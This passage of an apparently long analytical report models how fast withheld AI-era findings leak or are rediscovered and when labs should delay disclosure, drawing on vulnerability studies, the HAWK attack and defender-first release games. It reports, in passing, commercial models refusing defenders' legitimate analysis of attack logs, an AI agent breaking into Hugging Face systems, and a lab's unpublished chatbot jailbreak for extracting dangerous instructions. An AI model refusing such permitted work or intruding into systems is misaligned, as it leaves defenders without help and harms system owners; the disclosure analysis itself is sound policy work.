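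A cryptographic commitment is much simpler. The laboratory writes down its finding, runs the text through a standard function such as SHA-256, and publishes the resulting short fingerprint. Nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint, provided the laboratory first adds some random characters to the text so that people cannot test guesses. When the laboratory later publishes the text, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that nothing has changed. Google also published a fingerprint of its secret circuit with the proof.

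In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced that Anthropic's new model was strikingly good at computer security, and that the company had launched a project to use it to secure critical software. The model had found a large number of software flaws, and more than 99% of them were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic reported these flaws privately and published commitments to them instead of descriptions.

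Until the laboratory reveals the text, a commitment shows only that the laboratory wrote something down, not that the flaw is real or serious. A dishonest laboratory could also commit to a hundred guesses and later reveal only the three that turned out right. To prevent this, laboratories should say how many commitments they have made and promise to reveal all of them, including the mistakes.

Commitments did not persuade every critic. Flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and complained that a widely reported figure of 181 working exploits came from a test with only 250 runs. That objection was to evidence Anthropic had published, so the commitments could not address it. They should help later, as maintainers fix the flaws and outsiders can compare Anthropic's findings with its claims.

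Publishing harmless findings in full can also build trust. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with the same model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could show cryptographers what the model had done. People who have checked results like these have more reason to believe the company when it says it must withhold something.

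Trusted outside reviewers can judge whether a flaw is real and how much damage it could do, which a fingerprint cannot show. Such review works for almost any kind of finding, as long as the laboratory accepts the risk of a leak and cannot suppress the reviewers' verdict. Google's paper had authors from Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation, which may have reassured some readers, but their involvement was not independent review.

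The laboratory with the chatbot trick could publish a fingerprint of the exact wording and ask two outside chemists to examine the instructions. The chemists could then state publicly how dangerous they judged the instructions to be, without revealing them or the wording. Other developers would have good reason to look for similar weaknesses in their own models, and the laboratory could later prove what it had known and when.

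## How likely is a withheld finding to leak or be rediscovered?

Google kept its circuits secret, but another researcher published an equivalent design two months later. A laboratory considering withholding a finding needs a rough idea of how long it would stay secret. The rediscovery rate, λ, is the yearly rate at which a finding gets out by any route.

### Adding up the routes

A finding can get out in four ways.

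- In a leak, somebody who is allowed to know the secret passes it on, deliberately or by mistake.
- In a theft, an outsider breaks in and takes it.
- By inference, a reader works it out from what the laboratory has published, such as a software fix or a summary of results.
- In a rediscovery, another group makes the finding without any help.

If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose the laboratory with the chatbot trick puts the yearly rate at 0.05 for a leak, 0.02 for a theft, 0.08 for inference and 0.35 for rediscovery. Then λ is 0.50. The probability that the trick gets out during a delay of T years is:

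1 − e^(−λT)

At this λ, the finding has about a 1 in 730 chance of leaking or being rediscovered on any given day. Multiplying together the chances that it stays secret on each day of the delay gives e^(−λT), the chance that it stays secret throughout.

Three months: 1 − e^(−0.125) = 12%

One year: 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%

Two years: 1 − e^(−1) = 63%

Perfect security at the laboratory would remove the rates for leaks and theft from λ, but would lower the one-year probability only from 39% to 35%. Telling more people about the finding could easily raise it by more than that. If the 0.05 for leaks comes from ten people at 0.005 each, telling 40 more would raise λ to 0.70 and the one-year probability to 50%.

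### When one event changes the rates

This calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, but for AI findings they often don't. If a new model made the finding possible, anyone with a similar model can make it too. Suppose the laboratory made its finding with an unreleased model, and a competitor will release a comparable one in six months. The rediscovery rate is 0.35 per year until then and 3 per year afterwards, while the other routes stay at a total of 0.15 per year. Multiplying each total rate by the time it lasts gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 3.15 × 0.5 = 1.83, so the probability that the finding leaks or is rediscovered within the year is 84%, compared with 39% if the rates had stayed constant.

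Often the laboratory doesn't know whether others already have such a model. Say there is an even chance that λ is 0.1 or 2. The probability for one year is then the average of 10% and 86%, which is 48%. Putting the average λ of 1.05 into the formula would give 65%, which is too high. If six months pass and nobody else reports the trick, the chance that λ is 2 falls from 50% to 28%. This inference covers only finders who would report the trick. A criminal would keep quiet, so the silence is little evidence that no criminal has found it.

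Leaks and rediscovery can also make each other more likely. For example, even a rumor that a technique exists may prompt other groups to look for it.

### What software security measured before AI

The best data on λ come from software flaws, and most of these data are old. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) collected between 2002 and 2016 by a private research group they call BUSBY. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. This happened to 5.76% of the stock in a typical year, which corresponds to a λ of 0.06, and to 0.87% in a typical 90-day period.

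The same report supports a higher rate. Using the 127 exploits whose status and discovery date they knew, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw survives an average of 6.9 years before others disclose it, assuming the risk is the same every year. That makes λ about 0.145, or 13.5% a year, more than twice the better-known 5.76%. The figures differ partly because the 5.76% is a median across years and its base includes exploits of unknown status.

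Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead measured how often two separate parties reported the same flaw before the fix came out. This happened with 12.7% of the 2,679 mostly serious flaws they studied in four widely used programs. The share was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a cryptography library, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

The two studies differ mainly because they compare different searchers. Herr and colleagues counted any two people who reported the same flaw to its maker. RAND compared professionals with everyone who publishes. The professionals pick flaws that are useful for an attack and may look for them in unusual ways. Herr and colleagues also objected that RAND's usable sample was only about nine flaws a year. But if RAND's survival estimate is the better guide to its data, the disagreement is much smaller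 than the headlines suggested.

The timing of rediscovery matters more to a laboratory than the yearly total. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of second reports came within a month of the first. By three months, the share of flaws reported twice was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4 to 0.9 over that period, several times the rate for the whole year. This is partly because some flaws are easy to find, so a second person reports them early. But the count also stops when the fix is released, because nobody gets credit for reporting a public flaw. A withheld AI finding has no such cutoff, so the yearly figures are probably too low for it.

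Both studies also missed every finder who kept quiet and some who came forward. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that the first version of their paper had also overcounted, because it included duplicates that Google's own testing system had filed automatically. The revised figures exclude these duplicates but still count an outsider who finds the same flaw as that system. This is right for estimating λ, because two people who use the same tool both learn the secret.

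### Eleven reports of one bug

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) represents AI as a factor *k* that multiplies the rate at which people discover flaws. The size of *k* is an open question, but if it were 10, RAND's lower figure of 0.06 would become 0.6, and the chance of rediscovery within a year would rise from 6% to 45%.

Stories from 2026 suggest that the rediscovery rate can be very high. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes what happened to Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. In April he reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free, and the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Ten other finders in six weeks would be a λ of nearly 90 per year. But the press is more likely to cover a flaw with eleven finders than a flaw with one, so nobody should apply that rate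 to other findings.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. He stopped paying for reports of flaws in February 2026, after receiving many invented ones. In his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he said that many good reports now arrive. Duplicates are one problem, because more than one person runs the same tools.

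The finder of a flaw in open-source software and the software's maintainers customarily keep it under embargo until a fix is ready, but some maintainers have concluded that secrecy is pointless for flaws found by AI. In April 2026 the maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote to a security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could find such flaws, and to stop embargoing them. He also worried that flaws could leak in a new way, if an AI service trains on its users' prompts and then helps other users find the same flaws.

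In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) replied that this kind of leak is too slow to matter, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a model takes far longer. He also thought Stanley's assumption was too broad, because a flaw found with a small model on a home computer is easy to find again, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find may not be. He added that dropping the embargo would interrupt the people who write fixes without producing the fixes any sooner.

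Tarreau (2026), a developer who replied in the same discussion, agreed with Stanley. He thinks embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed for as long as the maintainers withhold a fix. He releases fixes immediately and removes unneeded details from the accompanying notes, but removing those details hides less than it used to. Anand used a language model and the published code of a fix for React, a popular web framework, to produce a working exploit in 30 minutes. This is the inference route, and it is available once a fix is published, however little the notes reveal.

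Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, reached much the same view as Tarreau in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He argues that attackers no longer need to read a disclosure when they can ask their own model. For both attackers and defenders, the hard part is working out which of the model's answers are real.

By the end of November the Linux kernel project had adopted this position. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the guide for version 7.4 has new rules for AI-found bugs. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) says these bugs now go through the public process without an embargo because AI finds the same bugs so fast that secrecy only delays the fix.

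For other software, the dispute is over the customary 90 days that a finder gives a company to repair a flaw before going public. Anand wants shorter deadlines. He argues that the custom assumes the finder is probably alone and the company has a comfortable head start, and that neither assumption still holds. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. She also wants much more investment in automatic repair.

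Withholding a flaw for 90 days was never as safe as it sounded. Even in 2017, Herr and colleagues' figures implied a one in five chance that someone else would find a serious Android flaw within three months. For that chance to reach one half, λ, the yearly rate of rediscovery, has to be about 2.8. The rate for Anand's online store was far higher, but a few striking cases can't show whether the same is true of most flaws.

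### What the tests of AI models show

Measurements from 2026 show little overlap between the flaws that different AI tools find, which at first seems to contradict the stories. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a November study in which the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct possible flaws they found, 100 came from just one model each, 20 from two, and one from all three. In August, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reported a similarly low overlap between AI security tools. Both figures come from companies that sell security products, and low overlap gives customers a reason to buy more of them.

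A laboratory withholding a flaw needs to know how likely it is that another model has found it too, which the same data can be used to estimate. Echo's three models made 143 finds, counting a flaw once for each model that found it, and 43 of those were of flaws that more than one model found. So if a laboratory had found one of these flaws with one model, there was on average a 30% chance that at least one of the other two had also found it in a single exercise.

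Repeated searches make rediscovery even more likely. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models files containing real flaws that an AI system had already discovered, and tested whether the models could find them. Repeated runs together found most of the flaws, though no single run did. Spreading the same number of runs across different models found more flaws than using one model, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped.

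*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had not been released to the public. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The 54 attempts cost about $152 in total. Six flaws are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result supports Dahlman's distinction, since two or three of the six were missed by all three models.

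None of these tests gives a value for λ, because they don't show how many people search the same code in a year. If one search has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 50 independent searches together have a 92% chance. Real searches miss some of the same flaws, so the true figure would be lower.

A laboratory can run a test like this on its own finding by giving public models the same problem many times without hints. It should run the models on its own computers to avoid sending the finding to an outside service. A small number of failures doesn't show that rediscovery is unlikely. If 20 runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% per run, and at that rate at least one of 50 searchers would almost certainly succeed. After 300 failures the rate is probably below 1%, which still leaves up to a 39% chance that at least one of 50 searchers would succeed.

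Readers may also be using one published warning as a guide to the next flaw. *X.js* (2026) studied public warnings about flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. Almost half of the warnings in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that the same package had already had and fixed, compared with at most 10% in each year through 2024. In AI agents and tools, 61 such repeats followed the previous warning by a median of 11 days. But the same pattern would appear if a single audit found several flaws at once, or if AI-written code kept introducing the same types of flaw.

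### The attack on HAWK

The clearest recent near-collision involves HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering as a future standard. Anthropic says Mythos took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halves the scheme's effective key strength. The company told HAWK's designers in June 2026, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published on 28 July.

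*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Hengyi Luo came forward on NIST's public forum with another attack, which GPT-5.6 had produced with minimal human guidance. It is weaker than Anthropic's and uses a different mathematical approach. Its preprint is dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic published and two and a half to seven weeks after Anthropic told the designers about its own attack.

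The delay let HAWK's designers help check the attack before the public saw it, and the announcement reached NIST's forum on the same day as the papers. Another cryptographer confirmed the result within hours. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the delay protected no users and the second attack did no harm.

Some delay was unavoidable because the findings had to be verified. Mythos took a week to find Anthropic's other result, on a reduced version of the AES cipher, and two researchers took nearly a month to verify it. Others may be getting close to the same result during that month, whether or not the laboratory intends any secrecy.

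Public information helped both teams. Two mathematicians had proved in 2025 that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack on HAWK possible, though they knew of no such symmetry. NIST had asked researchers to look harder at the assumption that later failed. HAWK had also just reached the third round of the competition, which made it a more attractive target. With capable models available from at least two companies, it is not very surprising that two attacks appeared in one summer.

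The case gives only a rough estimate of λ. Counting Luo's attack as a rediscovery gives one event in roughly six weeks, or about nine a year, but with a single event the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to nearly 50 a year. The case is also known partly because the two attacks came so close together, so nine a year is more likely to be too high than too low.

It is also debatable whether Luo's attack was a rediscovery. From 17 July, withholding the finding would no longer have protected HAWK's reputation, but it would have done almost as much as before to keep the stronger method from attackers, because Luo's weaker attack does not contain that method. A laboratory should therefore decide which part of its finding is dangerous before it estimates λ, since a rival may reach the conclusion without the method.

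### Leaks and thefts

Some withheld findings get out through carelessness or theft, although rediscovery gets most of the attention. In October 2026, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects reports of flaws and passes them to software makers, apparently sent several unfixed Linux kernel flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private security list. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) reports that two of them had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and could let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely. The organization handles such secrets daily, so its apparent mistake suggests that a laboratory with less practice should not assume its leak rate is zero.

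AI systems have leaked too. Meta began sharing its LLaMA language model with approved researchers in late February 2023, and about a week later someone posted its weights on the forum 4chan.

The best-known theft is of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, which a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish in August 2016. One of the exposed flaws made the WannaCry worm possible the next year. Herr and colleagues note that other people had previously found and used only one of five serious flaws in the release. They warn against reading much into such a small sample. Still, the other four suggest that theft can expose a flaw that others have not rediscovered.

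It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a finding leaked or was rediscovered. In the spring of 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Others published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. The Decoder reports that those who published it had found it independently. But another serious kernel flaw had become public a week earlier, and many people may well have learned from it where to look.

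### Estimates by kind of finding

The table gives λ per year and the chance that the finding gets out within three months. The chance is calculated assuming a constant rate unless otherwise noted.

| Kind of finding | λ per year | Chance within three months | Basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that professionals chose for attacks, before AI tools | 0.06–0.15 | 1–4% | Ablon and Bogart, 207 exploits | Moderate: measured, but old, and silent finders are missing |
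| Serious flaw in a popular program, before AI tools | 0.1–0.25 over a year, 0.4–0.9 at first | 10–20% (measured) | Herr and colleagues, Chrome, Firefox and Android | Good for its time, probably too low now |
| Flaw that a public AI model finds cheaply | Above 1, sometimes far above | At least 22% | Duplicate reports in 2026, *HoF-Bench* | Weak: a guess from anecdotes and tests |
| Flaw that took a restricted model or a large budget | 0.3–3, higher once similar models are public | 7–53% | *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* | Weak: a guess from six flaws |
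| Attack on a public cryptographic design | 0.2–50 | 5% to near certainty | HAWK | Very weak: one case |
| Result whose method is mostly public | 2–6 | 39–78% | GPT-2, copied in six months, and Google's circuits, matched in two | Weak: two cases, known because the copying succeeded |
| Chatbot trick or private training insight | Unknown | Unknown | No measured rate | None |

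## If others will find it soon, is there still a reason to wait?

A high λ isn't enough to show that holding a finding back is pointless, though researchers who expect a competitor to make the same finding within months often conclude that it is. They may be right, but that also depends on what the competitor would do with the finding and what the laboratory could get done first.

### Adding rediscovery to the rule

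The earlier rule was to wait if a(VI − V0) > ρV0, that is, if the expected gain from the test outweighs the loss from delay. Rediscovery adds one more term. On any given day there is a chance of about λ/365 that someone else gets the finding, through a leak or through their own work. Its value then changes from V0 to R, the expected net value of the outcome if someone else obtains the finding first. The rule becomes:

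Wait if a(VI − V0) > ρV0 + λ(V0 − R)

The total value of waiting until either the information or the rediscovery arrives is:

(a·VI + λR)/(a + λ + ρ)

The numerator weights each outcome by its arrival rate. The loss rate ρ appears only in the denominator because delay reduces the value of both outcomes. Requiring the fraction to exceed V0 and multiplying out gives the same rule.

In the example, V0 is 2, VI is 4.8 with the imperfect test, and a is 1, so the result takes a year on average. ρ is 0.16, a steady rate of loss that leaves about 85% of the value after a year, as before. The left side of the rule is therefore 2.8, and ρV0 is 0.32. Waiting is better as long as the last term, λ(V0 − R), is below 2.48.

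### When being overtaken does no harm

Suppose anyone who rediscovered the trick would publish it just as the laboratory would have. Then R equals V0, the last term is zero, and λ drops out of the rule. The laboratory should wait no matter how fast its competitors are, provided its silence doesn't change what they do.

| λ per year | Chance that the test result comes first | Value of waiting | Gain over publishing now |
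|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3.49 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.78 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.22 | 0.22 |

Early rediscovery shrinks the gain from waiting but doesn't reverse the decision to wait. A laboratory with a λ of 10 will almost certainly be overtaken before it learns anything, but being overtaken also ends the delay, after about a month on average, so the laboratory loses very little by waiting. However, its expected gain is so small that the specialists' fee might well exceed it.

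Researchers may see this differently from the public, because they lose the credit if someone else publishes first. If coming second were as bad for them as losing 1 unit of value, they would want to publish immediately once λ passed about 2.5, even though the public would still prefer them to wait.

### When the next finder keeps quiet

Criminals who find the trick don't publish it. They use it, and no developer repairs anything because no developer knows. Suppose that secret use is worth −40 if the extracted instructions are accurate and 0 if they are useless. At a 20% chance of harm, that averages −8. If half of all rediscoverers publish, which is worth 2, and half exploit the trick in secret:

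R = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−8) = −3

V0 − R is now 5, so waiting is better only if λ is below 2.48 ÷ 5, or about 0.5 a year. At the λ of 0.50 estimated earlier for this trick, waiting is worth 1.99, almost the same as publishing now.

Rediscoverers who publish do not affect this result, because for them R equals V0. Each one who uses the trick secretly lowers the value by 10, from 2 to −8. The laboratory therefore needs to estimate only how often someone who would exploit the trick is likely to find it, and should wait if that happens less than about once in four years. Nobody has measured this part of λ well, because the studies of software flaws could count only finders who came forward.

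The formula also leaves out anything that happens after criminals start using the trick in secret. A real laboratory would not know they had it and would keep waiting for its test. If it later published, developers could at least start repairs, so an R of −3 may be slightly too pessimistic.

### Private notification changes R

The laboratory can do something about R even if it can't slow its competitors down. It can tell the other developers privately, as Anthropic told HAWK's designers. If they repair their models well enough that secret use does no net harm, the −8 becomes 0:

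R = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Waiting is then better up to a λ of about 2.5, five times the previous limit.

Telling more people makes a leak more likely, but the laboratory can accept a fairly large increase in that risk. In the earlier example, telling 40 more people raised λ from 0.50 to 0.70. With R at 1 and λ at 0.70, waiting is worth 2.96, compared with 1.99 for waiting in complete secrecy. This gain depends on the developers making the repairs. If they do nothing, the laboratory has raised λ without changing R.

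Learning faster is the other way to make waiting worthwhile when rediscovery is fast. The table shows the highest λ at which waiting is still better than publishing now.

| Average time until the test result | Half of rediscoverers exploit it (R = −3) | After private notification (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 2.2 | 11 |
| 1 month | 6.7 | 33 |

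For a flaw that can easily be found with a public AI model, λ may be well above 1, so a laboratory that keeps the flaw entirely to itself can't justify studying it for a year. A one-month test may still be worthwhile. Anyone who expects others to find the flaw first should therefore look for a question that specialists can answer in weeks, even if the answer is less complete.

### Why a fixed delay is more fragile

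These limits assume that the answer could arrive on any day. Often it can't. If the specialists will report in exactly a year, the finding has to stay secret for all twelve months before the laboratory learns anything. Let p be the chance that someone else gets the finding within the year. With R equal to V0, waiting is worth:

0.85 × [(1 − p) × 4.8 + p × 2]

This is more than 2 only if p is below about 87%, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.1, so the result now depends on λ. At a λ of 3, a laboratory has a 25% chance of learning the answer before being overtaken if the answer could come at any time, but a 5% chance if it has to wait the full year. In the second case, it still faces the same loss of value while it waits.

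The fixed year is worthwhile only if p is below 31% when R is −3, or below 64% when R is 1. The formula applies the full 15% loss even if a competitor publishes in the first month. If the loss stopped on the day the competitor published, the 87% limit would rise to about 96%.

A laboratory that can't shorten its test can ask for interim results. If the specialists examine the most dangerous instructions in the first month, they may find a reason to withhold the trick or notify developers long before the final report.

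### When publishing would do harm

If the chance of harm is 40%, V0 is −6 and the laboratory would not publish today in any case. The earlier calculations put the value of never publishing at 0, which was correct only because nobody else could get the finding.

Suppose everyone who rediscovers the trick publishes it, so that R is also −6. With no test available, staying silent is worth λR/(λ + ρ), which is −4.5 at a λ of 0.5 and −5.6 at a λ of 2. Silence is still better than publishing, but at the higher rate it only postpones the same harm by six months on average.

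Silence can even be worse than publishing. If half the rediscoverers exploit the trick in secret, and secret use is worth −16 at this chance of harm, R is −11. At a λ of 0.5, silence is then worth −8.3, below the −6 from publishing. A laboratory in this position might publish a finding it expects to do harm, because otherwise criminals would use it against people who have had no warning. Private notification would usually be better than publishing or silence.

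The same problem affects findings that fail the test. With a 20% chance of harm, the specialists flag 20 findings out of 100, and publishing those 20 would be worth −14 each on average. The VI of 4.8 is correct only if withholding them is worth 0. If other people soon publish them anyway, the laboratory prevents none of the harm by withholding them, even though it has learned that they are dangerous.

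If all rediscoverers publish and nobody builds a defence, the gain from the test, VI − V0, falls from 2.8 to 0.68 at a λ of 0.5 and to 0.21 at a λ of 2. Waiting then stops being worthwhile at a λ of about 1.2, even though R equals V0. If half the rediscoverers exploit the trick in secret, the limit on λ falls from 0.5 to about 0.14. The higher limits hold only if the laboratory can make a flagged finding harmless before others get it, which in practice means getting somebody to build a defence.

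### Waiting until the defence is ready

The same calculation applies to a laboratory that has nothing to learn and is waiting for a repair. The rate at which the repair arrives, μ, replaces a, and the value of publishing after the repair replaces VI.

In the web server example, suppose that publishing the flaw today is worth −20, because attackers would read the details before anyone could install a repair. Publishing after the repair is installed is worth 3. If attackers find the flaw first and use it secretly, the outcome is worth −30. The rate at which someone else finds the flaw, λ, is 2 per year. Once told, the maintainers need three months on average to repair it, so μ is 4 per year.

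| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | −20 |
| Tell nobody | −27.8 |
| Tell the maintainers privately and publish after the repair | −7.8 |

Secrecy without notification is the worst of the three. With notification, the chance that the repair comes before the attackers is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%. Even if telling the maintainers raised λ to 3, notification would still be worth −10.9. But if the maintainers needed two years and λ were 4, waiting for them would be worth −25.4, and the finder should publish immediately so that users can at least switch the server off.

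### Why a deadline can speed up the repair

In that example μ was given, but in reality it depends on how hard the maintainers try, which the finder can influence. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled a public body deciding how long to keep a flaw secret and a software vendor deciding when to release the repair. They found the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society. The public body should respond by shortening the protected period, which pushes the vendor to finish sooner.

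A made-up example shows why this works. A vendor can repair a flaw in one month instead of three if it spends an extra 6. The two extra months would expose users to harm worth 10, but only 2 of that falls on the vendor, so without a deadline it takes three months. If the finder announces that it will publish the details after one month, leaving the flaw unrepaired by then would lose the vendor customers worth 8, so it spends the 6.

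According to Arora and colleagues, a longer deadline doesn't always produce a better repair. When some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the public body setting the deadline can put more pressure on the vendor and should make the deadline shorter. But workarounds can do harm, because the users who have them may leave the others worse off.

Arora and colleagues therefore give a reason, unrelated to learning, for setting a deadline. If a laboratory tells developers about the chatbot trick and promises to stay silent until they are ready, it removes their main reason to hurry.

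Even a patch released on time protects nobody until users install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the customary 90-day deadline works only if users install the patch faster than attackers can use it to work out an attack. Attackers used to need days or weeks to do this, and now they need hours.

Easier attacks can also strengthen the case for publishing. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker, in which releasing an update reveals to the hacker the flaw it repairs. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could search for an unknown flaw with little effort. Such a hacker learns little from the update, while the users who install it gain protection.

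### Who gets delayed?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks which people are held up by a delay in releasing AI model weights. In the paper's model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, can steal or build a substitute for the withheld weights. Defenders may or may not be able to get one, and opportunists mostly have to wait for a public release.

One policy in the model gives selected defenders the system first and releases it to everyone after a fixed window. The window is useful only if the defenders have their protection running before the adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ, adversaries get a substitute at a rate λS, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

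μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes within the window.

Commey gives an example in which the defenders need two years on average, so μ is 0.5, and the adversaries need three months, so λS is 4. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time. Making the window endless would barely help, because the first factor caps the chance of success at 1/9. Most of the benefit comes early, and a three-month window would already succeed 7.5% of the time. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the one-year figure to 20%. A laboratory with a window like this should help defenders finish sooner, for instance by paying for engineers, before it considers a longer delay.

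Restriction can also delay defenders more than adversaries. In Commey's baseline, an adversary takes 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and a defender takes 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, about 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have the capability. If both sides find the system equally useful, immediate release would therefore add more capability to defenders. The result reverses if adversaries get substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Release then adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year.

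Commey's evidence that restrictions can obstruct defenders is a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with an open model on their own machines. One incident can't show how common such refusals are.

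This is a reason to distinguish people who could rediscover a finding from people who could only read about it. A state agency may well be able to reproduce the chatbot trick, while a small company with a vulnerable chatbot probably can't. If the laboratory that found the trick says nothing, it delays the small company more. But opportunists such as amateur criminals wouldn't have found the trick themselves either, so nearly everything they know about it would come from publication.

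Commey compares four policies: keeping a model under the developer's control, the defender-first window, open release with safeguards, and open release with almost none. In the baseline, a window of 1.72 years is best, narrowly ahead of open release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The first column of figures gives the main results.

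| Policy | Best in this share of combinations | With narrower ranges | With wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release with safeguards | 43.6% | Largest share | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | – | – |
| Developer keeps control | 18.3% | 7.7% | 32.3% |
| Open release with almost no safeguards | 6.8% | 0.5% | 10.6% |

These percentages count made-up combinations, and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Commey made keeping control look about four times as attractive just by widening the ranges. The assumed benefits of openness affected the ranking at least as much as the adversaries' speed. The formula for the defenders' race is more useful to a laboratory than the ranking, because someone can estimate its inputs for a particular finding.

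The model applies only partly to findings. Its safeguards are restrictions built into a released AI system, which deter casual misuse even though experts can remove them, and a published paper has no close equivalent. The model also includes no new information during the window that could change the decision to release, so it covers waiting to build defenses but not waiting to find out whether the release would be harmful.

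Commey recommends tying a window to completed work, such as tested repairs and protected systems, and reconsidering it if a substitute appears or a promised repair is not delivered. Otherwise nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

### A head start of 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues studied a similar choice and concluded more confidently that defenders should go first. In their game, a laboratory with a new AI model can release it to everyone, withhold it, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers. Defenders then race to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a shipped patch.

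The attacker's route is shorter, so giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. Landolt and colleagues estimated how likely each step is to succeed in a week. If both sides have Anthropic's Mythos, those estimates imply that an attacker needs about 7 weeks to be ready and a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a repair. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, getting ready takes nearly 12 weeks, so the defender finishes first.

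In the game, the best policy for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. This made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under a public release. Withholding the model from everyone was worse than the head start, because it left both sides with the old model and the attacker with the shorter route. Across four moves from one model to the next, giving defenders the model first was best in 80% to 95% of 150 random draws of the estimates.

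Anthropic similarly gave selected organizations early access to Mythos so they could look for flaws in software. Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of Mythos.

The 24-week figure is less reliable than the general conclusion. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, supplied the success rates. Landolt and colleagues had no data on how much a laboratory loses with each week of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. They present the result as a strategy, not a precise duration.

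They also assumed that attackers can't get the new model during the window. Commey is more pessimistic and models adversaries who keep looking for substitutes and may find one in the first month. The two results are compatible, because a head start helps when defenders turn it into protection quickly and is nearly worthless when attackers get an equivalent first. Neither analysis includes favored defenders who leak.

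For a finding, private notification is the closest equivalent to a defender-first release. The comparison with withholding from everyone applies particularly well here, because a laboratory that finds a flaw and tells nobody leaves the maintainers with all of the longer route still ahead of them.

### The Paraphrase Project

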